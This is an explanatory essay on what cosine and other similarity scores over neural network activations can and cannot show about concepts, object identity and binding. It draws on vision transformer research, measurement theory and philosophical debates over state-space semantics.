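# What Similarity Measures on Neural Network Activations Can and Cannot Show About Concepts and Object Identity

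## Activation vectors, distances and three meanings of "the same object"

A vision model is a neural network that takes images as input. Each of its layers turns the numbers it receives into new numbers for the next layer. The list of numbers that a layer produces for an image, or for part of one, is called an activation vector, or embedding. Researchers compare these vectors to find out what a network has learned. When the vectors for two photographs are close together, researchers often conclude that the network represents both as showing the same kind of thing, or even the same object.

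Engineers routinely rely on this closeness. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) started from 1.2 billion web images and used an existing network to select which ones to train on. For each picture in the larger curated collections, it typically retrieved the four web images with the nearest vectors. These images only had to be useful for training, which is a much weaker requirement than supporting claims about concepts or object identity.

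### From an image to its vectors

Many current vision models are vision transformers, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) presented in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The network cuts the image into equal squares called patches. It lists the pixel values of each patch, multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length, and adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) used images of 518 by 518 pixels and patches of 14 by 14, which gives a 37 by 37 grid of 1,369 patches. The "Large" version of the original design has 24 layers, and each patch vector has 1,024 numbers. One photograph therefore yields over a thousand vectors at every layer, and anyone who wants a single vector for the photograph has to choose how to obtain it.

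In each layer, self-attention updates every patch's vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the patches, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. After the first layer, a patch's vector therefore includes information from outside its own square. For example, the vector for a patch on a car door may carry information about the wheels or the street.

To represent the whole image, Dosovitskiy and colleagues added a learned vector, the class token, which corresponds to no patch but passes through all the layers with the patch vectors. Its final state serves as the whole-image vector. Another option is to average the patch vectors. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) compared images in this way at successive layers of one model, and also took the mean and the maximum similarity over pairs of patches.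 These choices can give different results, because a single pair of well-matched patches is enough for a high maximum, while an average also includes the background. A whole-image vector has no separate entry for each object, so comparing two of them cannot show which wheel in a picture goes with which door, which requires patch vectors.

Four models come up repeatedly in this research:

- DINOv2 is self-supervised, meaning that it learns from images without labels or captions: a "student" network learns to match a "teacher" network's output for a different crop of the same image, and for patches hidden from the student.
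- CLIP learns from images and text together, through what *Region-Based Representations Revisited* (2024) describes as contrastive training to match the two.
- MAE, the masked autoencoder, learns by reconstructing hidden parts of an image from the parts that remain.
- VGGT, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *VGGT*, takes anything from one to hundreds of views of a scene and learns to predict the camera positions, the depth and 3D location of each pixel, and the paths of points from view to view.

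Of these, only VGGT is explicitly trained to relate different views of the same physical scene. DINOv2's crops come from a single photograph, a caption such as "a red car" fits many cars, and MAE fills in the missing parts of each image separately. There is therefore little reason to expect that, in the other three models, activations for the same object will be closer across viewpoints than activations for different objects. This could still arise as a side effect of training, so it needs to be tested.

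### Measures of closeness

A within-model similarity is a score for how close two activation vectors of the same model are. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the field, give the standard formulas. For vectors x and y with n coordinates each:

- Dot product: x·y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ
- Euclidean distance: ‖x − y‖ = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²]
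- Cosine similarity: cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), where ‖x‖ = √(x·x) is the length of x
- Correlation distance: 1 − r(x, y), where r, the Pearson correlation, is the cosine similarity of the two vectors after one subtracts from each the mean of its own coordinates

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Doubling one vector doubles the dot product and usually changes the Euclidean distance, but it does not change the cosine or the correlation. If all the vectors have the same length L, cosine and Euclidean distance rank pairs by similarity in the same order, because ‖x − y‖² = 2L²(1 − cos(x, y)). If the lengths differ, the two measures can rank pairs differently.

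None of the formulas takes the network's later layers into account, so a coordinate that the next layer ignores is treated the same way as one the output depends on. Scores that compare two whole models, such as representational similarity analysis and centered kernel alignment, start from tables of similarities within each model, so they also depend on which formula is used.

### Category, individual and binding

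Two cars, A and B, are the same model and colour but differ slightly in wear. "The same object" can mean three things here.

Category sameness means that two inputs fall under the same concept. Any picture of A and any picture of B meet this condition, since both show cars, and cars of the same model. Individual identity means that two images show the same object. A front photograph and a side photograph of A meet this condition, but a photograph of A and a photograph of B do not, however alike the cars look. Object binding means that two parts of a single picture belong to the same object. If A and B stand next to each other in one photograph, a patch on A's door and a patch on A's wheel belong to the same object, but a patch on A's wheel and a patch on B's wheel do not.

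Resemblance is a poor guide to binding, since the two wheels look nearly identical and the door looks nothing like the wheel. Li and colleagues made the problem hard on purpose by building a test image from two identical red cars, a third red car of another brand and a red boat. A model could bind every patch in such an image correctly and still be unable to find car A again in a second image. A model can also sort cars from boats without doing either.

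Individual identity has a limit that the other two relations lack. If A and B looked exactly alike, no model or person could tell from appearance alone which of them a second photograph showed, though their positions would distinguish them within one photograph. Tests of individual identity therefore use objects that look different. In the task Bonnen and colleagues used, each trial has two images of one object from different viewpoints and one image of another object, and the correct answer is the image of the other object. Because the objects differ in shape, a correct answer shows that the model or person matched a shape across viewpoints, which is somewhat less than keeping track of an individual.

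### The two cars as vectors

A made-up model shows how a similarity score can mislead about whether two activations come from the same individual object. Its four coordinates stand for front view, side view, car A and car B. Car A from the front is (3, 0, 1, 0), car A from the side is (0, 3, 1, 0), and car B from the front is (3, 0, 0, 1).

| Measure | A front and A side (one car) | A front and B front (two cars) |
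|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1 | 9 |
| Euclidean distance | 4.24 | 1.41 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Correlation distance | 1.5 | 0.17 |

On every measure, the two different cars are closer than the two views of one car. Bonnen and colleagues scored DINOv2 on their task by taking the image with the lowest cosine similarity to the other two as the odd one out. Here the side view of A has similarities of 0.1 and 0, so this method selects it, but the correct answer is B.

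Yet the last two coordinates identify the car perfectly. They are (1, 0) in both pictures of A and (0, 1) in the picture of B, so the cosine over these two coordinates alone is 1 for the same car and 0 for different cars. The full cosine does not separate the cars this way because the viewpoint accounts for nine tenths of each vector's squared length.

The scale of a coordinate can be arbitrary. Multiplying the two car coordinates by ten changes the cosines to 0.92 for the two views of A and 0.08 for A and B from the front, which reverses their ranking. If the next layer's weights for those coordinates are divided by ten, the network's outputs stay the same. Klabunde and colleagues credit Raghu and colleagues with the general argument that a linear layer can undo any invertible linear change in the layer before it. Cosines at one layer can therefore support opposite conclusions about two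 networks that behave identically.

The result also depends on which pictures are compared. Car B from the side would be (0, 3, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0 to A from the front. If the candidates were all side views, A would score 0.1 and B would score 0, so the higher cosine would identify the right car. The 0.9 is not good evidence of category sameness either, because all of the pictures show the same model of car, including the pair that scored 0.1. The high score follows the viewpoint, which is a confound here, meaning a property that varies together with the one of interest and could produce the same similarity score.

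### What a concept could mean for a vision model

The claim that a model "has the concept" of a car can mean at least three things. In the weakest sense, the concept is a category, and the model has it if some boundary in activation space puts cars on one side and everything else on the other. Members of the category need not be close together. The two pictures of A, for example, lie far apart, but a boundary in the last two coordinates still separates them from B.

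On a second reading, a concept is a direction in the activations. Moving a vector along that direction adds more of the concept, whatever else the image contains. In the toy model, the direction for "car A" is the third coordinate. For real models, this reading is a working assumption. Li and colleagues invoke a "linear feature hypothesis" and assume that each patch vector is the sum of one part for the patch's features and another for the object it belongs to. They list this clean split as a limitation of their study.

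On the most demanding reading, a concept is the ability to sort cases correctly, including unfamiliar ones, and to generalise from some members to others. Vectors alone cannot show whether a model has this ability. The toy model has a direction for car A, but if no later step uses the third coordinate, that information cannot affect the model's output.

### From closeness to sameness

The inference from similarity scores to concepts or identity has three premises and a conclusion:

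1. Two activation vectors are close under a chosen measure.
2. The measure tracks a relation that the model uses.
3. The closeness comes from the shared category or the shared individual, and not from a confound.

So the model treats the two inputs as the same.

"Treats as the same" has to refer to something the model does, such as giving interchangeable outputs for the two inputs on a given task. Otherwise the conclusion only repeats the first premise. "Same" also has to keep one meaning throughout the argument. Evidence that two pictures of cars share a category is not evidence that they show the same car, even if the similarity score is very high.

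The first premise is plain arithmetic once someone has fixed the layer, the vectors and the formula. But similarity scores vary by degree, while two things are either the same or not, so calling two vectors "close" also requires a threshold or a set of other images for comparison. Measurement theory helps clarify what the scores mean and which comparisons between them make sense, and mathematical proofs help establish how much a full table of scores determines about the vectors.

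The second premise has some support. Suppose a later step reads a vector by taking its dot product with some fixed weights w. The readings for x and y can differ by at most ‖w‖ ‖x − y‖, so vectors that are close enough must give nearly the same reading. But two vectors can be closer together than other pairs and still not be close enough. With weights (0, 0, 1, −1), the toy model's reading is 1 for car A and −1 for car B from the front. This difference of 2 is the most the bound permits, since ‖w‖ and the distance between the vectors are both √2. The two views of A are three times as far apart but give the same reading.

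Interventions give the most direct evidence on whether a model uses a relation. Researchers change the part of the activations that carries the relation and check whether the output changes. Li and colleagues did this by shuffling the same-object component among patches, though they say they have not established a causal link between object binding and performance on later tasks. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a frozen model's activations, give weaker support because they show only that the information can be read from the activations. A model may also use a relation that the chosen measure misses. For their main accuracy test of VGGT, Bonnen and colleagues took the model's choices from its confidence in its own depth predictions, not from cosine similarity. Philosophical arguments also bear on this premise, because a pattern of similarities might fit several relations equally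 well and leave open which concept, if any, the model has.

The third premise depends on the choice of images. Klabunde and colleagues describe work by Cui and colleagues showing that inputs that already resemble each other produce similar activations in early layers, whatever the network has learned. Because of this confound, two random networks could score as more similar than two networks trained for the same task. Experiments with planted answers can rule out such explanations because the experimenter knows which property produced the closeness. Tests across viewpoints can rule them out for individual identity by making the same object look different and different objects look alike. Comparisons with human judgements are less helpful unless the images separate the confounds in the same way. For example, a person may rate two front views of cars as very similar because both are cars, while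 a model's activations may be similar because both cars face the camera.

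## What kind of measurement a similarity score is

The cosine of two activation vectors is easy to compute, but it may or may not measure how far a model treats two inputs as the same. The representational theory of measurement, which David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky set out in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), offers a way to approach this question.

According to this theory, numbers measure a quantity only if they mirror relations that people can observe without the numbers. To measure length, for example, one lays rods side by side to see which is longer, and joins them end to end. The observations have to follow certain rules: if rod a is longer than b, and b is longer than c, then a must be longer than c. If the rules hold, one can prove that some assignment of numbers fits the observations, and also how much freedom remains in choosing the numbers. That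 freedom defines the type of scale:

- **Ordinal:** any renumbering that keeps the order is equally good. Only claims about order make sense, such as "a and b are more alike than c and d".
- **Interval:** the zero and the unit are free, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Claims that compare differences also make sense.
- **Ratio:** only the unit is free, as with metres and feet. Claims such as "twice as far" make sense too.

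A claim makes sense on a scale if it stays true under every renumbering the scale allows. Calling 20°C "twice as hot" as 10°C fails this test because the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F.

Measuring similarity starts from comparisons between pairs in the model's behaviour, such as giving a and b the same label more often than c and d. If these comparisons contradict each other, similarity cannot be measured even on an ordinal scale.

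### What a cosine of 0.8 supports

A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 36.9 degrees. *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026) illustrates this with the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The cosine does not depend on vector length, so it leaves out any information the length carries, such as the model's confidence.

Several other formulas rank pairs of vectors in the same order as the cosine does, but they disagree about how much further apart one pair is than another:

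| Measure | Pair with cosine 0.8 | Pair with cosine 0.4 | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 36.9° | 66.4° | 1.8 |
| 1 − cosine | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Euclidean distance at unit length | 0.63 | 1.10 | 1.7 |

Claims about differences in similarity also depend on which formula is used. A drop in cosine from 1 to 0.9 increases the angle by about 26 degrees, while an equal drop from 0.1 to 0 increases it by about 6. Unless the model's behaviour gives a reason to prefer one formula, a cosine supports at most an ordinal claim, and only within one model and one layer.

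Researchers rarely give such a reason for their choice. In *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, Grujičić and Illari reviewed comparisons between vision networks and brains and found studies that used correlation, cosine, Euclidean distance, Mahalanobis distance and the dot product, usually without careful theoretical justification. They note that different measures can lead to different conclusions.

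Comparing raw scores across models is even riskier. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, tested six text encoders (networks that turn sentences into vectors) on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. All six ranked the pairs much as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86. But pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 (on a 0-to-1 scale) for one encoder and 0.189 for another. The share of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 was 17.5% for one encoder and 84.5% for another, while people rated 24.5% of the pairs that high.

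Tacheny addressed this by fitting an increasing curve for each encoder to convert its cosines to the scale of human ratings. Among pairs scoring at least 0.8, the share that people also rated at least 0.8 ranged from 29% to 73% across encoders before calibration and from 79% to 86% after. The converted scores did not match human ratings on two other datasets, where people had rated sentences under different instructions. Calibration takes its scale from the ratings, so it can't be more reliable than they are. It also can't correct an encoder that ranks pairs in the wrong order.

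Whether two images show the same object is not a matter of degree, so it cannot be rated on a scale. One could instead convert each cosine score into the share of image pairs with that score that show the same object, but this share would depend on how many same-object pairs the collection contains.

### Tversky's objections to distance

Six years after *Foundations of Measurement*, Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, questioned whether distance is a good model of similarity in the first place. Any distance δ has to satisfy three axioms:

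- **Minimality:** δ(a, b) ≥ δ(a, a) = 0. This makes every object equally similar to itself. But people do not recognise all identical pairs as "same" equally often, and in some recognition experiments they mistake an object for another one more often than they identify it correctly.
- **Symmetry:** δ(a, b) = δ(b, a). But people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea, and an ellipse to be more similar to a circle than a circle is to an ellipse.
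- **The triangle inequality:** δ(a, b) + δ(b, c) ≥ δ(a, c). But Jamaica is similar to Cuba because of geography, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of politics, while Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all.

Tversky considered symmetry the clearest failure. The triangle inequality is harder to refute because it adds distances together, which ordinal data do not allow.

These objections are about human judgement and may not apply to networks, but they show what a cosine cannot express. Every vector has a cosine of 1 with itself, and swapping two vectors does not change their cosine. If a classifier labels ellipses as circles more often than it labels circles as ellipses, the cosine between an ellipse and a circle cannot reflect this. "Cosine distance", 1 − cosine, also violates the triangle inequality, though not for the reason in the Cuba example. For three unit vectors at 0, 20 and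 40 degrees, the distance between adjacent vectors is 0.06, but the distance between the first and last is 0.23.

Tversky's alternative was to describe each object by a set of features. If A and B are the feature sets of objects a and b, then the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here f measures how salient a set of features is, θ is the weight for the shared features, α for the features only a has, and β for the features only b has. If α and β differ, similarity can be asymmetric.

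Tversky followed measurement theory in deriving this formula. He started with an ordering of pairs by similarity, assumed that it satisfies five conditions, and proved that an interval scale of this form then exists. One condition is that adding a shared feature increases similarity. Researchers who use cosine similarity start with its formula instead, and may never check whether the model's behaviour fits it.

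The weak point of Tversky's approach is its reliance on features, since any test of its conditions depends on how one describes the objects. *On the similarity of features* argues that people identify features by judging similarity, so features cannot be the independent starting point the theory needs.

### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman's 1972 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity* makes a more radical objection, that calling two things similar tells us almost nothing unless we say in what respect. Any two things share countless properties, and if every set of things counts as a property, all pairs share equally many. Four photographs, for example, can form sixteen sets, and any two of the photographs appear together in four of them, whether or not they show the same car. Some properties therefore have to count for more than others, and which ones depends on the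 purpose. At an airport, a pilot cares about a suitcase's weight, while a passenger cares about who owns it.

A common reply is that similarity does depend on context, but that the context can be built into the measure through weights. *Respects for similarity* (1993) agrees that we must specify the respects in which two things are similar, but argues that comparing the things helps determine those respects. This view keeps similarity useful in psychology but gives up on a single answer to how similar two things are.

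The scales of the coordinates already act as weights in a cosine. In the two-car model, the score of 0.9 for cars A and B from the front comes entirely from the front-view coordinate, and the score of 0.1 for the two views of A comes entirely from the car-A coordinate. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, split up real scores in a similar way. They used independent component analysis, a statistical method, to find axes that people can interpret, and read the cosine as a sum of similarities along those axes. This identifies the respects in which two vectors are similar, but the task has to determine which respects should count. For matching individual cars, the car coordinates should count and the view coordinates should not.

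Another reply is based on what similarity is for. Hahn et al. (2003) name the psychologist Roger Shepard's spatial account and Tversky's model as the two classical approaches to similarity. In 1987 Shepard proposed a universal law of generalisation, under which the probability g that a person or animal extends a learned response from one stimulus to another falls roughly exponentially with the distance d between them (g = e^(−kd)). Shepard worked out the distances from the responses, not from physical properties of the stimuli. If half of the responses carry over at one distance, the law predicts that a quarter will carry over at twice that distance, so even a claim about the ratio of two distances can be tested.

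One could run a similar test on a vision model by training a new response on one image and measuring how strongly it carries over to others. If this depended on activation distance in a regular way, the distance would be meaningful for that model. But it would still measure how readily the model generalises, and a model may have good reason to generalise from one car to a different car.

### Why a threshold cannot define identity

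Identity is transitive, so if photographs 1 and 2 show the same car, and photographs 2 and 3 show the same car, then photographs 1 and 3 do too. Similarity above a threshold is not transitive. For example, two unit vectors might count as "the same" if their cosine is at least 0.9. With vectors at 0, 20 and 40 degrees, neighbours have a cosine of 0.94 and count as the same, but the first and third have a cosine of 0.77 and do not. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 would make all three count as the same, but a vector at 60 degrees would then match the one at 20 degrees and not the one at 0.

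Binding and membership of one fixed category have the same structure. For example, if a wheel and a door both belong with the bonnet, they belong with each other. A threshold on the score can still give the right answers for a particular set of images if the images of each object form a tight group far from all the others. The score is then a good indicator of identity within that set, but it is still not the same relation as identity.

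One response is to link images in a chain, so that two photographs count as showing the same car if a series of close neighbours connects them. Suppose 18 photographs taken around a car have activation vectors at 20-degree steps around a circle. Linking joins all 18, including opposite ones with a cosine of −1. This relation is transitive, but it has drawbacks.

A single false link merges two cars completely. Two cars with 18 photographs each have 324 cross-pairs. If each pair independently had a 0.1% chance of passing the threshold by mistake, the chance of at least one false link would be 28%. Whether two photographs count as showing the same car would also depend on which others are in the collection. Deleting photographs that connect the others could split one car into two, even though the remaining photographs are unchanged.

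A stricter rule, which requires every pair in a group to pass the threshold, avoids false chains but splits photographs of the same car into different groups. In this example, no group could have more than two members, so the 18 photographs would count as at least nine cars. Other clustering methods also guarantee transitivity by assigning each vector to exactly one group, but they can put two almost identical vectors in different groups.

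In all of these cases, transitivity comes from the clustering rule, not from the similarity score. Unless the model does something equivalent to the clustering, the groups reflect the analyst's procedure more than what the model treats as one object.

### Rescaling the two cars

The coordinates of the vectors have been fixed so far, but they can be rescaled without changing the model's output if the next linear layer cancels the rescaling, as in the two-car model. The rescaling can still change the cosines. For example, multiplying the two view coordinates by 1/6 raises the cosine for the two views of A from 0.1 to 0.8 and lowers the cosine for A and B from the front from 0.9 to 0.2.

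For any scaling factor s, the two views of A score 1/(9s² + 1) and the two cars score 9s²/(9s² + 1). We can choose s to give the two views any score between 0 and 1 without changing what the model does. The ranking flips at s = 1/3, so even which pair scores higher depends on the choice of coordinates.

This freedom, which is part of a much larger family of changes that leave a network's outputs alone, depends on what happens to the vector next:

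| What comes after the vector | Can later weights cancel an uneven rescaling? |
|---|---|
| A linear layer | Yes |
| ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero), then a linear layer | Yes, if all the factors are positive |
| A smooth nonlinearity such as GELU, then a linear layer | In general, no |
| Layer normalisation, then a linear layer | In general, no |

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Uneven rescaling changes the mean and standard deviation by amounts that vary between images, and fixed weights cannot compensate for that. However, the operation usually ends by multiplying each coordinate by a learned factor. If a researcher takes the vectors after this step and a linear layer follows, the weights can again compensate for uneven rescaling. In the original vision transformer, layer normalisation comes before every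 self-attention step and every small feed-forward network, so the vectors passing between layers can be rescaled much less freely than those in the toy model.

In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) demonstrated the effect in small trained networks by transforming a hidden layer and adjusting the classifier after it to compensate. In a network for handwritten digits, cosine similarities changed by 0.13 on average while every prediction stayed the same. In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, stronger distortions changed the nearest neighbour of 37% of the images, again without changing any predictions.

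Cain chose these transformations by hand, and training may not produce anything like them. Klabunde and colleagues report a similar objection from Kornblith and colleagues, that linear transformations affect training. Two networks with the same outputs could therefore still end up with similar scales in practice. That would make the scores repeatable, but it would not cause training to make the car coordinates larger than the view coordinates.

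### Steck and colleagues on cosine, and the replies

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) had already shown the problem in recommender systems. The paper studies linear models that give each user and each item, such as a film, a vector and predict the user's interest in the item from the dot product of the two vectors. Multiplying each coordinate of the item vectors by its own factor, and dividing the same coordinate of the user vectors by that factor, leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the cosines between items.

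Whether training determines the factors depends on the penalty used to keep the numbers small. A penalty on the product of the two learned matrices does not determine them. In one extreme case, Steck and colleagues could choose the factors so that every item had a cosine of zero with every other item. Separate penalties on the user vectors and the item vectors make the cosines unique, but the researchers consider it an open question whether those cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, and found that reasonable choices of scale gave very different results for which items were alike.

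They blame this freedom, not the cosine itself. Their suggested remedies include training the model on cosine similarity directly, standardising the data beforehand, and computing cosines in the original data space instead of the learned one.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues in response that the freedom disappears if training forces every vector to have length 1. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training is not enough, because by then the arbitrary factors have affected their directions. CLIP and several other contrastive models meet the condition because they scale their final vectors to length 1 before computing the training loss.

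But Bouhsine's proof has a gap, because stretching one coordinate can offset shrinking another. For example, two items at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have a cosine of 0. Multiplying their first coordinates by 1.22 and their second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Both still have length 1, but their cosine is now 0.5. A third item at (1, 0) would rule out this rescaling, because its length would become 1.22. The conclusion therefore holds when the vectors point in enough different directions, as they probably do in a large trained model.

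The defence applies only to the vectors that training normalises, so it does not cover CLIP's hidden layers. Even for CLIP's final vectors, a fixed scale does not help tell similar cars apart, because one caption can fit many of them.

Cain proposes setting the scale after training by whitening the vectors, which transforms them so that every direction has the same average squared size across a dataset. In the two-car model with all four pictures (A and B, each from the front and the side), whitening makes the scores independent of the original, arbitrary scale. But it gives a score of 1/3 both to the two views of A and to the front views of A and B, so these scores can't be used to determine whether two pictures show the same car.

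### Tests that a measure of sameness would have to pass

Psychologists face a similar problem when they measure things like intelligence that nobody can observe directly. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it claims to measure. The usual checks translate to similarity scores as follows:

| Check | For "same concept" | For "same individual" |
|---|---|---|
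| Convergent: the score agrees with independent evidence | It is higher for inputs that the model labels alike | It agrees with the model's choices when it has to find an object again |
| Discriminant: the score does not follow other properties | It does not rise because two images share a background or viewpoint | It does not rise because two different cars face the same way |
| Predictive: the score forecasts new behaviour | It predicts how the model will sort unfamiliar examples | It predicts whether a response to one view of a new object carries over to another view |

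Two different cars of the same model should score high if the measure is for shared concepts and low if it is for object identity, so a single score with a single threshold cannot pass the checks in both columns.

Discriminant failures are easy to miss when scores look sensible overall. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) reports a regression on 2,710 pairs of word uses with the same meaning. With other factors held constant, the cosine was about 0.01 lower for each doubling of the word's frequency. At that rate, two uses of a common word would score roughly 0.1 lower than two uses of a word a thousand times rarer, even though the meanings match equally well in both pairs.

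*Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz and Buehler, 2026) gives an example of a planned set of checks, though for people's written definitions rather than vision models. Durstewitz and Buehler asked 125 participants to define nine concepts, such as "rose" and "jacket", and turned the definitions into vectors with a text encoder. Definitions of "rose" had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 with each other, 0.60 with definitions of "flower" and 0.33 with definitions of "jacket", which is the expected order.

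In a harder, predictive check, participants also chose which of two descriptions better fitted their idea of a concept, for example a tall oak or a potted orchid for "plant". The researchers predicted that each person would choose the description closer to that person's own definition. These predictions were correct 63.0% of the time. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time, and participants repeated their own choices 89.3% of the time. Predictions based on another participant's definition were correct 60.6% of the time, so only a small part of the accuracy reflected anything specific to the person.

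The 50% baseline is also easy to beat. According to the study's counts, always picking the more popular answer to each question would have been correct about 72% of the time. Using that rule requires knowing the answers in advance, so the comparison is not fair, but it shows how much of a prediction task can depend on general tendencies. A test of "same individual" in a vision model has the same weakness if some objects are easier to match than others, or if the right answer usually has the same background or pose. The score would then have to beat a prediction from those properties alone, not just random guessing.

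## Philosophical arguments about whether similarity relations can fix a concept

Researchers usually treat a similarity score as evidence about the concepts a model has. Some philosophers and psychologists have proposed that a representation gets its content from its similarities to other representations. On this view, an activation pattern stands for cars because of how close it lies to the patterns for vans, boats and everything else. A full table of similarities would then determine which concepts a model has, and two models with the same table would have the same concepts.

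### Concepts as positions in a space

In 1970 Shepard and his fellow psychologist Susan Chipman pointed out that the brain's representation of a square should be more closely related to its representation of a rectangle than to its representation of a flash of green light, but does not have to be square itself. They called this a second-order isomorphism, meaning that the relations among representations mirror the relations among things, even if no single representation resembles its object. In their experiment, people compared the shapes of US states, once from the names alone and once from outlines, and the two sets of judgements had much the same structure.

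Shimon Edelman applied the idea to vision in *Representation Is Representation of Similarities* (1998). A visual system could store a few reference shapes and describe any new shape by how similar it is to each. A hatchback might be very similar to a stored estate car, fairly similar to a van and unlike a boat. The system could use these similarities to place the hatchback among other shapes without listing its parts.

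The philosopher Paul Churchland based a theory of meaning on similarity, which its critics named state-space semantics. In this theory, a concept is a region in the space of a network's possible activations, and concepts are more similar the closer their regions are. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, describe his simplified example, in which every face has a position in a three-dimensional space whose dimensions correspond to properties that affect how similar faces look. Churchland thought the real space for faces had at least twenty dimensions. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, credit the theory with explaining why people largely agree about what is similar to what, and why they identify a word faster after seeing a related one.

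### Fodor and Lepore's objection

Churchland wanted similarity of content to replace sameness of content, which is hard to define for people with different beliefs. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore argued in 1992 that it cannot. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Two concepts are similar if they have similar positions in the same state space.
2. To compare the concepts of two people or two networks, one therefore has to know when two spaces are the same.
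3. Two spaces are the same only if their dimensions are the same. The relevant dimensions are properties that things can have, such as the width of a nose.
4. Two dimensions are the same only if they stand for the same property, which means having the same content.

So one needs sameness of content in order to measure similarity of content.

Fodor and Lepore also ask where the dimensions get their meaning. If part of what makes a concept the concept of an apple is its position on a redness dimension, then redness can't get its meaning from apples. Placing redness in some further space raises the same question about that space's dimensions. They take Churchland to hold that the dimension means redness because of its causal relation to red things. But they object that the concept of a dog could then get its content from its causal relation to dogs, and its position in the space wouldn't be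 needed to explain that content.

They doubt that similarity would be enough even if someone found a good way to measure it. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is comatose. A theory that assigns words only a range of similar meanings cannot determine when sentences are true.

### Laakso and Cottrell's reply

Laakso and Cottrell answered that one can compare two spaces without matching their dimensions. In each network, they compute the Euclidean distance between the activation vectors for every pair of inputs, and then they correlate the two lists of distances. With m inputs, each list has m(m − 1)/2 entries, however many units the network has.

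For example, a network with two units might give three inputs the vectors (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4), while a network with three units gives them (1, 1, 1), (1, 7, 1) and (1, 1, 9). The distances are 3, 4 and 5 in the first network and 6, 8 and 10 in the second, so the correlation is 1.

Neuroscientists later faced the same problem when matching units in a model to channels in a brain recording. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) presented a method, now known as RSA, that avoids this matching by comparing each system's table of distances, called a dissimilarity matrix.

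To test their method, Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They varied the input format to imitate species with different senses. Three formats encoded measurements of the light from each sample, and a fourth gave only the sample's number in a list grouped by colour. Networks trained on the same format had correlations above 0.87 with each other, and correlations across the three measurement formats were above 0.8. In a second experiment, networks with 3 to 10 hidden units that shared a format had an average correlation of 0.93.

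The agreement across "species" is less impressive than it looks because two of the three measurement formats were almost perfectly correlated before any training, and the third correlated at about 0.6 with both. The list numbers were the only really different sense, and in the second experiment the networks that used them correlated at only about 0.3 with those that used measurements. Laakso and Cottrell think shorter training is the likely reason. Both groups had still learned to sort the colours, so they had the same colour concepts if correct sorting is enough, but mostly different ones if the pattern of distances determines content.

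### Whether the reply works

Churchland called the method "a decisive answer" to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore responded that he had confused two kinds of space. The dimensions of a neural space are neurons, while those of a semantic space are properties such as nose width. Matching distances may show that creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, but it doesn't follow that those states mean similar things.

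Laakso and Cottrell showed that two spaces can be compared without sharing dimensions, which undermines the third step of the original argument. But their conclusion that matching points represent the same thing depends on Churchland's assumption that distances capture content, which Fodor and Lepore dispute.

The method also needs information that the distances do not contain. Laakso and Cottrell label each point with the stimulus that produced it. Suppose four stimuli produce the activations 1, 2, 8 and 9 in a network with a single unit. Reversing the order of the points leaves the distances unchanged, so without labels nobody could tell which end of the line stands for which stimuli. The labels solve this by recording what caused each activation, so the comparison relies on causal relations as well as similarity.

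Differences in background knowledge also make it hard to say how similar two people's concepts are. In one of Fodor and Lepore's examples, one person thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* argues that Churchland's supporters cannot use Laakso and Cottrell's simulations to determine how similar these two people's concepts of Nebraska are. The networks all learned the same five labels for samples from the same collection, so the simulations did not include such differences in background knowledge.

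### Same distances, different properties

In a supplement to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues use two people's ideas of a dog to illustrate the difference between a concept's position in a representational space and its meaning. One person represents dogs as small and medium in speed. The other represents them as low in usefulness and medium in furriness. Dogs have the same position in both spaces, but the two people think of them quite differently.

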